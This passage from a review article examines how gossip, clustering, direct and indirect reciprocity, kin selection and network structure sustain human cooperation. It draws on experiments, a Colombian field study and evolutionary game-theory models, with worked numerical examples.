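The argument is plausible, but it depends on a threshold that Spencer chose afterwards because it reproduced the collapse. Even with that threshold, the model gives only a 29% chance that all 23 runs would collapse. Suri and Watts mention three unusually generous runs, all on the paired cliques and the cycle, which are both clustered. This fits Spencer's account, but three runs are weak evidence. Participants with two generous computers as neighbours contributed less than those with one, which counts against the account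 because an extra cooperative neighbour can never make anyone less cooperative in a threshold model.

Even if Spencer is right, clustering helps by separating groups so that defection can't spread between them, and nobody in the model warns others about cheaters.

### How many neighbours?

Most experiments on fixed networks have had results similar to Suri and Watts's. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, analysed the choices of 400 people who played the prisoner's dilemma on a grid, some with fixed neighbours and some with neighbours who changed after every interaction. They describe cooperation in such experiments as substantially lower than the models predict. In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, cooperation started at an average of 69.5% across all conditions and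 fell to 42.8% on fixed networks by the fifteenth and last round.

Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static Network Structure Can Stabilize Human Cooperation*, found that cooperation stayed high when the ratio of benefit to cost, b/c, was greater than the number of neighbours, k. It declined when the ratio was no greater than k, or when the experimenters kept reshuffling the players. With b = 3 and c = 1, fixed ties would therefore sustain cooperation among people with two neighbours but not among people with four.

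This condition may explain several earlier failures. In the game of Suri and Watts, everyone had five neighbours, and a contribution that cost the giver 0.6 was worth 2 to the neighbours, a ratio of 3.3. In the 2011 experiment by Rand, Arbesman and Christakis, where cooperation also fell on fixed networks, participants started with nearly four neighbours and the ratio was 2. The condition includes the number of ties but not clustering or reputation, so it doesn't support the idea that mutual friends make people cooperate.

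### A direct test of the Raub–Weesie model

Raub and Weesie's theory predicts that cooperation is easier to sustain if people learn how their partners treat others. Rapoport, Diekmann and Franzen (1995) first tested this in *Experiments with Social Traps IV*. Cooperation was higher when participants received this information. Corten and colleagues used the published graphs to estimate the difference at about 19 percentage points. But Rapoport and colleagues reported no significance tests, and their analysis did not account for how choices within a group influence one another.

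Corten and colleagues ran a closer test with 156 people in groups of six. In each of 40 periods, the computer paired every participant with two of the other five, and they could cooperate with one and defect against the other. Two cooperators earned 40 points each and two defectors 20. When only one player defected, the defector earned 60 and the cooperator nothing. Participants in half of the groups saw only the outcomes of their own games, while those in the other half saw every game in their group. With these payoffs, the theory requires a δ of at least 5/7 (about 0.71) without the extra information and 1/2 with it.

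| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Groups (participants) | 14 (84) | 12 (72) |
| Effect of information on cooperation, periods 1–35 | Slightly lower (P = 0.28) | Slightly higher (P = 0.20) |
| Effect on cooperation when two people first met | Lower (P = 0.22) | Lower (P = 0.62) |

None of these differences is significant, and pooling the two experiments left almost no overall difference (P = 0.82). In periods 30 to 35, about half of all choices in the first experiment were cooperative, with or without information. In the second, 28% were cooperative in one condition and 35% in the other. The published table lists 35% for the uninformed groups, but according to the text the informed groups cooperated more, so the table's column labels are probably swapped.

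In both experiments, informed participants were slightly less cooperative when they first met. This result is the most damaging to the theory, because people who cooperate out of an expectation that news of cheating will spread should do so from the start, before they have learned anything about each other.

The samples may have been too small to detect a modest effect. Corten and colleagues calculated that five groups could detect a difference of 19 points, assuming a standard deviation of 10 points between groups. In the last periods of their first experiment, the standard deviations were 13 and 19 points. By a rough calculation, seven groups per condition would detect a 19-point difference only about half the time with that much variation. The two experiments together would have had a good chance of detecting a 19-point effect, but not a 7-point one.

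### Why did information not help?

Corten and colleagues considered several explanations but could test only some of them.

| Possible reason | What they did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Participants weren't anonymous enough | Ran two groups at once in the second experiment and reshuffled them after practice | Still no significant effect |
| Mistakes do more damage when everyone sees them | Compared how much cooperation varied between groups near the end | More variation with information in the second experiment (P = 0.05), no clear difference in the first (P = 0.21) |
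| People learn from experience instead of looking ahead | Used the same comparison | Can't be told apart from the effect of mistakes |
| Participants had too much information to process | Not tested | Unknown |
| The game had a fixed end | Left out the last five periods, but never varied the length | Unknown |
| The stakes were too low | Not tested | Unknown |

Mistakes could easily cancel the benefit of information. Suppose Ada, in a group of six, accidentally defects against Ben, and everyone follows the model's strategy of refusing anybody they have seen defect. If only Ben knows, one of the group's 15 pairs stops cooperating. If everyone knows, all five of Ada's partners refuse her. Each refusal is also a defection that the others see, so cooperation soon ends in all 15 pairs. Information about others therefore makes groups either very cooperative or very uncooperative, depending on whether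 anyone defects by mistake. This would explain why the informed groups varied more.

Participants in the experiment by Corten and colleagues also saw the games of their partners' partners, so they could in principle have distinguished retaliation from unprovoked defection. Participants in the experiment by Rapoport and colleagues saw only what their partners had done. Corten and colleagues speculate that the extra detail made people punish defection less severely or overwhelmed them.

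In the second experiment, informed groups cooperated more overall but not at first, which fits the idea that people gradually learned which partners were worth cooperating with. In a trust-game experiment by Buskens and others that Corten and colleagues cite, participants also responded to what they had learned about a partner's past, but there was much less evidence that they thought ahead about their own reputation. If people behave this way, Cleo will refuse Ada once she hears what happened to Ben, but the prospect of that refusal won't have deterred Ada.

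The payments may also have weakened the incentive to cooperate. Participants received 30 points for each of the three people they didn't meet in a period, regardless of their choices. A group that always cooperated earned 170 points per person per period, and one that always defected earned 130. In theory, the fixed 90 points shouldn't matter, but they make cooperation look less rewarding, because 170 against 130 seems a smaller gain than 80 against 40.

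The game's length is another problem. Corten and colleagues expected the fixed end to affect only the last few periods, as it usually does in long games. But an indefinite game that lasts 40 periods on average has a δ of 0.975, well above both 0.5 and 0.71, so the theory allows cooperation in both conditions, even without information.

In groups of six, cooperation would be possible with information but not without it only if δ were between 0.5 and 0.71, which means games of only two to three and a half periods on average. A larger group would allow a longer game. Among 100 people who each meet two others per period, cooperation without information requires a δ of 0.98, so at a δ of 0.975 only informed players can sustain it.

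### Games along real social ties

Field researchers can study people whose reputations already exist. Redhead, Gervais and colleagues (2024) did this in four rural communities in Colombia, in the study reported in *Evidence of direct and indirect reciprocity in network-structured economic games*. They showed 496 people photographs of the adults in their community and let them make three kinds of decision:

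- In the giving game, participants received coins worth about 5 to 8 dollars, which they could keep or place on other people's photographs.
- In the taking game, a coin lay on every photograph, and participants could take as many as they liked. About 20 to 25 dollars was at stake.
- In the punishment game, participants received about 3 dollars, and each 1,000 pesos they spent reduced another person's earnings by 4,000.

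Participants also placed tokens on the photographs of people they considered especially generous or selfish. They knew whose photograph they were choosing, but nobody found out who had given to them, taken from them or punished them, so the ratings reflected life in the community rather than the games.

Depending on the community, people gave to between 5% and 22% of the others, took coins from between 41% and 59%, and punished only 1% to 3%.

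The analysis separated what was specific to each pair from each person's general habits, such as giving to or receiving from many people. The table shows correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

| | Coastal | Lowland | Highland | Altiplano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 186 | 154 | 45 | 111 |
| *Within pairs* | | | | |
| Ben gives to Ada, and Ada gives to Ben | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
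| Ben gives to Ada, and Ben rates her generous | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Ben punishes Ada, and Ben rates her selfish | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| *Across the community* | | | | |
| Many people rate Ada generous, and many give to her | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Many people rate Ada selfish, and many punish her | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| Many people rate Ada selfish, and many take from her | −0.09 | 0.04 | 0.36 | −0.16 |

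The rows for pairs fit direct reciprocity. People gave to those who gave to them, although neither could see the other's choice, so their choices in the games seem to have reflected existing relationships. The highland community was small and its members rarely punished anyone, so its two punishment figures are very uncertain.

The results in the whole-community rows fit indirect reciprocity, since a person's general reputation predicted how others treated them even after accounting for each pair's own relationship. People with a reputation for generosity received more gifts and lost fewer coins. Those with a reputation for selfishness were punished more, but outside the highland community they did not reliably lose more coins.

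Other findings fit indirect reciprocity less well. How someone treated people in general did not reliably correlate with how people in general rated or treated them. For example, participants who took coins from many others were no more likely to be punished. Indirect reciprocity requires conduct to affect reputation and reputation to affect treatment, and the study supports the second step much better than the first. Taking was secret in the game and may often be secret in real life, which would weaken the link between conduct and reputation.

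In the coastal and altiplano communities, people whom many considered generous were also considered selfish by many others. Redhead and colleagues suggest that the poorest people may seem selfish because they have little to give, and that others give to them because they need it. Some participants said they took from wealthy people, especially stingy ones, and spared those in need, so they considered wealth and need as well as reputation.

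The study can't establish cause and effect, because Redhead and colleagues did not change anyone's reputation and had no data on kinship. If people both help their relatives and think them generous, helping someone and thinking them generous would be correlated even if nobody cared about reputation. Because every decision was secret, the games also could not show whether people behave better when others can hear about their decisions.

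### Does clustering cause cooperation?

The studies give little direct support for the claim. Suri and Watts varied clustering, but their participants had no news about anyone beyond their neighbours. Corten and colleagues varied the news participants received, but everyone in a group could meet everyone else, so clustering never changed. Sommerfeld and colleagues showed that gossip changes how people treat a partner, but they did not place participants on a network. None of these experiments varied the number of shared contacts across fixed networks where victims could warn only their own contacts.

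Clustering and cooperation do occur together in the field. In the Colombian giving networks, two people tied to the same person were about 3.6 times as likely to be tied to each other as two people picked at random, except in the highland community, where they were about twice as likely. Apicella, Marlowe and colleagues (2012), in *Social networks and cooperation in hunter-gatherers*, found similar clustering among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania. Contributions to a public goods game differed greatly between Hadza camps but were similar within each camp.

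We would expect this pattern if mutual friends enforced cooperation, but it could have other causes. Relatives and neighbours help each other and know each other, and generous people may seek out one another's company. Corten and colleagues suggest that cooperation may create cohesion, which agrees with the experiments in which being able to drop cheaters led participants to form clusters.

A direct test would need fixed partners, separate choices for each partner and gossip that travels only along ties. Suppose everyone has four partners and meets one at a time, with b = 3 and c = 2. Without gossip, deterring a cheater requires a δ of at least 0.89. If the four partners all know one another and warn each other at once, 0.67 is enough. With δ = 0.8, a game would last five rounds on average, and in theory cooperation could survive in cliques of five but not on a network without triangles.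 The experiment would also have to record first-round choices, made before any warning has gone out. If participants in cliques cooperated more only in later rounds, clustering would be helping people avoid cheaters without deterring anyone from cheating.

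## How does reputation compare with direct reciprocity, kinship and network structure alone?

People in a close-knit group have reasons to cooperate besides gossip. They are often related, they meet again, and they copy one another. In *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, Nowak (2006) gave a short condition for when each of these mechanisms can lead to cooperation. Four of his rules apply to people on a network, and the fifth concerns competition between groups. The table applies the four to the standing example, with b = 3 and c = 1.

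| Mechanism | Condition | With b = 3 and c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct reciprocity | δ > c/b, where δ is the chance that the same two people meet again | δ must exceed 1/3 |
| Indirect reciprocity | q > c/b, where q is the chance of knowing the partner's record | q must exceed 1/3 |
| Kin selection | r > c/b, where r is the partners' relatedness | Siblings (1/2) pass, cousins (1/8) fail |
| Network reciprocity | b/c > k, where k is the number of neighbours | Two neighbours pass, four fail |

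### Where the conditions come from

In Nowak's model of direct reciprocity, cooperators play tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the partner's last move. Against a player who always defects, tit-for-tat earns the same as GRIM, so the condition is again δ > c/b. With δ = 1/2, two cooperators play two rounds on average and earn 4 each, while a defector who meets a cooperator earns 3.

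Indirect reciprocity doesn't require the same two people to meet again. Cooperators help everyone except people they know to be defectors, so they earn b − c when they meet each other. If a partner knows a defector's record with probability q, the defector expects to earn (1 − q)b. Cooperators do better if b − c > (1 − q)b, or q > c/b, the condition that Kim and Murase also found. Nowak's version avoids the problem of justified refusals because nobody thinks worse of a cooperator for refusing a defector.

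Kin selection can sustain cooperation because relatives can inherit the same gene for helping. Suppose everyone plays with a relative, and a share x of the population carries a gene that makes them help. A carrier's relative inherits the same gene from a common ancestor with probability r, and otherwise carries it with probability x, like anyone else. Carriers therefore receive help with probability r + (1 − r)x and non-carriers with probability (1 − r)x. The difference is r, however common the gene is. Carriers gain rb more than non-carriers from being helped and lose c by helping, so the gene spreads if rb > c.

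For siblings, rb is 1.5, which is more than the cost of 1. For cousins it is 0.375, and selection would favor helping a cousin only if b were above 8. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane joked that he would jump into a river to save two brothers or eight cousins, the numbers at which his genes would break even.

Nowak expresses all four mechanisms as changes to the payoffs of the donation game, though network reciprocity needs a longer derivation. The table shows what "you" get in each case.

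| | Both cooperate | Only you cooperate | Only you defect | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 2 | −1 | 3 | 0 |
| Direct reciprocity, δ = 1/2 | 4 | −1 | 3 | 0 |
| Indirect reciprocity, q = 1/2 | 2 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Siblings, r = 1/2 | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Network, k = 4 | 2 | −0.4 | 2.4 | 0 |

The sibling row adds half of your sibling's payoff to your own. The network row moves 0.6 from a defector to a cooperator whenever the two meet, to represent competition between neighbours.

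Cooperating with a sibling is better whatever the sibling does, because it yields 3 rather than 2.5 if the sibling cooperates and 0.5 rather than 0 if the sibling defects. With four neighbours, defecting is better whether or not the partner cooperates. Under either kind of reciprocity, cooperating is better only if the partner cooperates too, so reciprocity can protect existing cooperation but can't start it from one cooperator. With q = 1/2, cooperators earn more than defectors only once they make up more than half of the population, and with q = 0.4 they must make up more than three quarters.

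Multiplying the row for direct reciprocity by 1/2 gives the row for indirect reciprocity. Ito and Tanimoto (2020) point out in *Correction to ‘Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes’* that this holds generally, and they put the two kinds of reciprocity in one class and kin, group and network mechanisms in another. Both kinds of reciprocity depend on how likely a cheater is to meet somebody who knows about the cheating, and under direct reciprocity that can only be the victim.

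### Cooperation without reputation or memory

In models of network reciprocity, players have no memory, and cooperators help all their neighbours while defectors help none. In *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, 2006), one randomly chosen player dies at each step. The dead player's neighbours then compete to fill the place with a copy of themselves, and higher earners are more likely to succeed. In social terms, this is a person reconsidering what to do and copying a neighbour.

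Suppose Ada, a cooperator, and Eve, a defector, are both neighbours of Ben, who is about to reconsider his strategy. Ada gives up c to provide b to each of her k neighbours. Strategies spread from neighbour to neighbour, so cooperators tend to live near other cooperators. Ohtsuki and colleagues calculated that Ada has, on average, exactly one more cooperator among her k − 1 other neighbours than Eve has. Ben treats both women alike, so his own behaviour cancels out. Ada therefore receives b more than Eve but gives up kc, and Ben is more likely to copy her than Eve if b > kc. If b = 3 and c = 1, Ada does better than Eve when each has two neighbours, but worse when each has four.

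The rule b/c > k rests on several assumptions:

- The population is much larger than k. Taylor, Day and Wild (2007), in *Evolution of cooperation in a finite homogeneous graph*, derived the exact condition for highly symmetric networks, b/c > k(N − 2)/(N − 2k), where N is the population size. With four neighbours each, b/c must exceed 4.02 among 1,000 people, 4.3 among 100 and 16 among ten.
- Selection is weak, meaning that the game has only a small effect on whom people copy.
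- People give up their own strategy before choosing whom to copy. If they may also keep it, in proportion to how well it has done, the condition becomes b/c > k + 2. With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperation then fails even on a ring, where everyone has two neighbours.
- The network stays fixed, and people play with the same neighbours they copy.

The order of births and deaths matters most. Suppose successful players are chosen to reproduce before anyone dies, and their copies replace random neighbours. Ada and her neighbour Eve now compete directly. Ada still has one more cooperator among her other neighbours than Eve has among hers, but Eve also has Ada. Both receive the same help and only Ada gives any, so Ada does worse however large the benefit. Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016), in *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs*, found that this holds on networks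 where everyone has the same number of neighbours, however the cooperators are arranged at the start.

Zukewich, Kurella and colleagues (2013), in *Consolidating Birth-Death and Death-Birth Processes in Structured Populations*, call this sensitivity to the order of events troubling, because births and deaths in real populations don't follow a strict order. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* (2019) compares four possible orders. Network structure helps cooperation if chance picks a person first and payoffs then decide which of the neighbours spreads or disappears. It has no effect if payoffs decide the first step, because everyone in the population then competes with everyone else. The network rule therefore depends on many details of how people learn from each other that nobody has measured.

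Network reciprocity would disappear if people calculated their best reply instead of copying, because refusing saves c whatever the neighbours do. Takács and colleagues report that imitation favours cooperation more than best replies do, and conclude that the effect of a network depends on how its members change their strategies. In the 2014 experiment by Rand, Nowak and colleagues, cooperation lasted only when b/c was greater than k, but the participants could also respond to what their neighbours had done.

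Here too, "favoured" means only that a single cooperator in a population of defectors is more likely to take over than a player whose strategy makes no difference, who would take over 1% of the time in a population of 100. If the cost of cooperating makes others 1% less likely to copy a cooperator, the formula in the source for the next paragraphs gives a chance of about 1.2% on a ring and 0.9% with four neighbours, so nearly every lone cooperator disappears in either case.

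### Any network

Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*, extended the rule to networks in which people have different numbers of ties, and ties of different strength. They trace strategies backwards. Ben copied his from a neighbour, who copied it from another, so the history of Ben's strategy is a random walk through the network. Two people have the same strategy if their walks have met at a common source. Let t₁ be the average time two such walks take to meet if they start from two neighbours, and t₂ and t₃ the same for the two ends of a random walk of two or three steps. Selection favours cooperation if t₃ is greater than t₁ and

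b/c > t₂ / (t₃ − t₁).

A cooperator competes with people two steps away for the place between them. The longer t₂ is, the more often those rivals are defectors, who avoid the cost of helping. The rivals' neighbours are three steps from the cooperator. If t₃ is much longer than t₁, the cooperator's neighbours are cooperators far more often than the rivals' neighbours are, so she receives more help than her rivals do.

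In David-Barrett's ten-player networks, where everyone has four ties, t₁ is 9, t₂ is 8 and t₃ is 9.5, so b/c must exceed 8/0.5 = 16. This threshold is the same for all 59 networks, from those with no triangles to the one with a clustering coefficient χ of 0.7, because the formula has no term for clustering when everyone has the same number of ties.

Costs and benefits don't simply add up in his game, so it needs a different version of the formula. Selection then favours cooperation if σR + S > T + σP, where σ depends on the network. With R = 1, S = −1.6, T = 1.5 and P = 0, σ would have to exceed 3.1, but it is 1.13 on these networks. Network structure alone could not have supported cooperation on any of them, so the advantage of triangles in his simulation must come from gossip.

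The same holds on a larger scale. Among 1,000 people with four ties each, the threshold is 4.02 both in a network where nobody's friends know each other and in the earlier ring of 200 tight groups of five, although gossip spreads far more slowly in the ring.

Network reciprocity benefits most from strong ties between pairs of people. Suppose everyone has one close partner and three other contacts, and interacts with the close partner w times as often as with each of the others. In a large population, the threshold for b/c is (w + 3)²/(w² + 3), which is 4 when all four ties are equal, 3 at w = 3 and 1.6 at w = 10. Cooperation with b = 3 and c = 1 becomes possible once people interact with (and copy) their closest partner more than three times as often as each of their other contacts. Gossip works better when people spread their interactions more evenly, because two people who deal almost only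 with each other have hardly anyone to warn.

Small changes to a network can greatly change the threshold. In a star, where everyone is tied only to a central hub, one-step and three-step walks end in the same places, so t₃ equals t₁ and no benefit is large enough. Linking the outer people in pairs creates triangles and lowers the threshold to 8 in a large star. Joining two large stars by a tie between their hubs lowers it to 2.5 without creating any triangles.

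Allen and colleagues also calculated the threshold for 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 people. In 29% of them, selection could not favour cooperation at any benefit. In the rest, the threshold was always higher than the average number of ties. The result also depends on which ties researchers count. When they counted every association observed between zebras, the herd behaved like a population without structure, but a version of the network that emphasised preferred companions could support cooperation.

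The method is still used, for example in *Social comparison shapes the evolution of cooperation in structured populations* (2026). *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* (2019) warns against ranking networks by their thresholds alone. A threshold shows where selection begins to favour cooperation, but not how likely a cooperator is to take over, which can differ between networks.

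### Does it matter whether my partners know each other?

Under direct reciprocity, ties among a person's partners make no difference. If Ada's four partners form ties with one another, the δ needed to deter her stays at 2/3, because none of them reacts to what she did to the others. According to David-Barrett, the number of others each party deals with may matter in a theory of two-party cooperation, but how those others are connected does not.

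Once partners gossip, the required δ falls to 1/3 if all four know one another. The same effect appears in Nowak's q. Suppose Ada has cheated one partner, and victims warn only their own contacts. The chance that another of her partners, picked at random, has heard about it is χ, so with b = 3 and c = 1, χ would have to exceed 1/3 for gossip alone to deter her. Using χ for q is a rough approximation, since q rises as she cheats more people or as listeners repeat the story.

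| | What people need | When it fails | Effect of more ties | Effect of shared contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reciprocity | To recognise partners and remember what they did | Partners rarely meet again | Each partner matters less | None |
| Indirect reciprocity | To learn how people treated others, usually through language, and to judge it alike | News is missing, false or disputed | More people to cheat, and more who may hear | A warning can reach the next partner |
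| Kin selection | To live near relatives or recognise them | Partners are distant relatives, or relatives compete with each other | Close relatives run out | None, though relatives usually know each other |
| Network reciprocity | To copy successful neighbours | People have many equally strong ties | Requires a larger benefit | None if everyone has equally many equal ties |

Nowak compares direct reciprocity to barter and indirect reciprocity to money, with reputation as the currency. Indirect reciprocity is demanding because people have to follow a changing network of relationships as well as their own dealings. He believes that only humans engage in it fully, although some animals show simple forms of it.

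Mistakes do little harm under kin selection and network reciprocity, because players don't react to what others did. Under tit-for-tat, one accidental defection starts a long series of retaliations. The strategy win-stay, lose-shift restores cooperation faster by repeating a move that went well and changing one that didn't. Suppose Ada and Ben both use it and Ada defects by accident. She gets 3 and defects again, while Ben gets −1 and switches to defecting. Both then get 0, so both return to cooperation.

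Under indirect reciprocity, mistakes can also spread to other people, as in the models with private opinions.

### Is network reciprocity kin selection by another name?

Ohtsuki and colleagues noticed that b/c > k resembles the rule for relatives, b/c > 1/r. They suggested that 1/k measures a kind of social relatedness, since a person with few friends depends more on each of them.

Taylor and colleagues went further and derived the network condition from inclusive fitness, the method biologists use for kin selection. It adds up an action's effects on everyone's reproduction, weighting each by how closely the person affected is related to the actor. Offspring in these models settle next to their parents, so neighbours are often relatives. Taylor and colleagues therefore see the mechanism as cooperation among relatives who have not moved far apart.

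The calculation has to include the people who lose out. If Ada helps Ben, he is more likely to fill the next empty place near him, and someone else is less likely to. When a death comes first, that person is typically two steps from Ben and no more closely related to Ada than he is, so helping him can spread her genes. When a birth comes first, Ben's extra offspring replaces one of his own neighbours. These include Ada herself, so on average they are more closely related to her than Ben is, and helping him does not spread her genes.

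Grafen (2007), in *An inclusive fitness analysis of altruism on a cyclical network*, shows why 1/k is not itself a relatedness. On a ring of N players, neighbours are related by (N − 5)/(N + 1), which is 0.94 when N is 100. Under the kin rule with the original b and c, cooperation would then spread whenever b/c is above about 1.06, but the correct threshold is 2.04. Grafen gets the correct threshold by recalculating the costs and benefits to include the effects of competition.

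In the donation game, the two descriptions make the same predictions, so choosing between them is largely a matter of language. Allen and colleagues point out a limit to this equivalence. Inclusive fitness assigns each person a separate effect on everyone else, which works if a gift is worth b whatever the recipient does. In a game like David-Barrett's, where the value of cooperating depends on the partner's choice, a single person has no such separate effect, although other researchers have proposed versions for pairs or family lines.

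The distinction still matters when researchers collect data on people. If strategies spread by imitation, "relatives" are people who copied the same source, and a genetic test would not identify them. Researchers could therefore confirm that neighbours share habits without learning whether they are genetically related.

### Combining experience and gossip

Direct and indirect reciprocity differ only in whose experience people act on, so one model can contain both. Let λ be the probability that each of Ada's other partners learns how she treated Ben and acts on it. At λ = 0 only Ben refuses her, which is direct reciprocity, and at λ = 1 all her partners do. On a network where victims warn only their contacts, λ equals χ.

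The two kinds also allow the same amount of forgiveness. Suppose cooperators help a known cheater with probability p. Under indirect reciprocity she then receives help with probability 1 − q + qp, and cheating doesn't pay as long as

p ≤ 1 − c/(bq).

The less people know about their partners, the stricter they have to be with those they do know about. With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperators can forgive up to two cheats in three when q = 1, one in three when q = 1/2, and none when q = 1/3. The same limits apply to direct reciprocity, with δ in place of q. Theorists call the forgiving strategy generous tit-for-tat in direct reciprocity and generous scoring when it relies on reputation.

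Whether people should rely on their own experience or on gossip depends on how often they meet and how accurate the gossip is. Among four partners with δ = 0.9, direct reciprocity is enough to sustain cooperation, and gossip only adds the risk of false accusations. With δ = 0.5, direct reciprocity fails without gossip. This agrees with the simulations of Righi and Takács, in which direct reciprocity did best unless players' memory was limited.

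*The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity* (2024) adds generalized, or upstream, reciprocity to a model that combines the direct and indirect kinds. Each player regards the current partner as in good or bad standing, and strategies differ in how much they weigh what the partner did to the player, what the partner did to others, and how other people have treated the player. *Stable strategies of direct and indirect reciprocity across all social dilemmas* (Hübner, Schmid and colleagues, 2025) extends the comparison beyond the donation game.

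### Families, cities and gossip

Kinship also affects gossip, because relatives form triangles. If Ben and Cleo are both Ada's siblings, they are normally each other's siblings too. Large families therefore support cooperation both because siblings satisfy r > c/b and because they can warn one another about everyone else.

David-Barrett builds his Structural Microfoundations Theory of modern societies on this. Falling fertility, migration and urbanisation change the mix of relatives and friends in people's networks. This lowers clustering, which makes gossip less effective and cooperation harder to maintain. He proposes that the responses of people and societies include more frequent norm violations, friendships based on similarity, a greater role for law, and ideologies that borrow the language of kinship.

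Arithmetic supports the first step in this chain. If every couple has five children who all survive and have five of their own, each person has 4 siblings, 8 aunts and uncles by blood, and 40 first cousins. With two children per couple, the numbers are 1, 2 and 4.

Whether clustering falls as a result depends on who takes the relatives' place. Suppose Ada always has 20 contacts. If 12 are relatives who all know each other and the other eight are friends who know none of her other contacts, her χ is 132/380, or 0.35. With four relatives and 16 friends who know none of her other contacts, it falls to 0.03. But if those 16 friends all know one another, it rises to 0.66. The prediction that smaller families weaken gossip therefore depends on friends being less connected to each other than relatives are. David-Barrett himself describes a drive towards highly clustered groups of friends in societies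 where fertility has fallen, and asks whether it makes their networks more likely to fragment.

The rest of the chain has been modelled but not measured. His papers use models to link demographic change to network structure, and he describes the effect of clustering on cooperation as a central assumption of those models. His simulation of gossip illustrates that assumption but does not include births, moves or cities. The Colombian and Hadza studies measured clustering and cooperation in real communities but did not follow either through a fall in fertility.

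Demographic change also affects the other mechanisms, so a fall in cooperation wouldn't show that gossip had weakened. Smaller families leave people with fewer relatives to help, which reduces cooperation through kin selection. Migration makes it less likely that the same two people meet again, which undermines direct reciprocity even where nobody gossips. In a city, a cheater can replace lost partners quickly. To isolate the effect of gossip, researchers would have to compare people who have equally many relatives, meet their partners equally often and can replace them equally easily, but differ in how many of their partners know each other.
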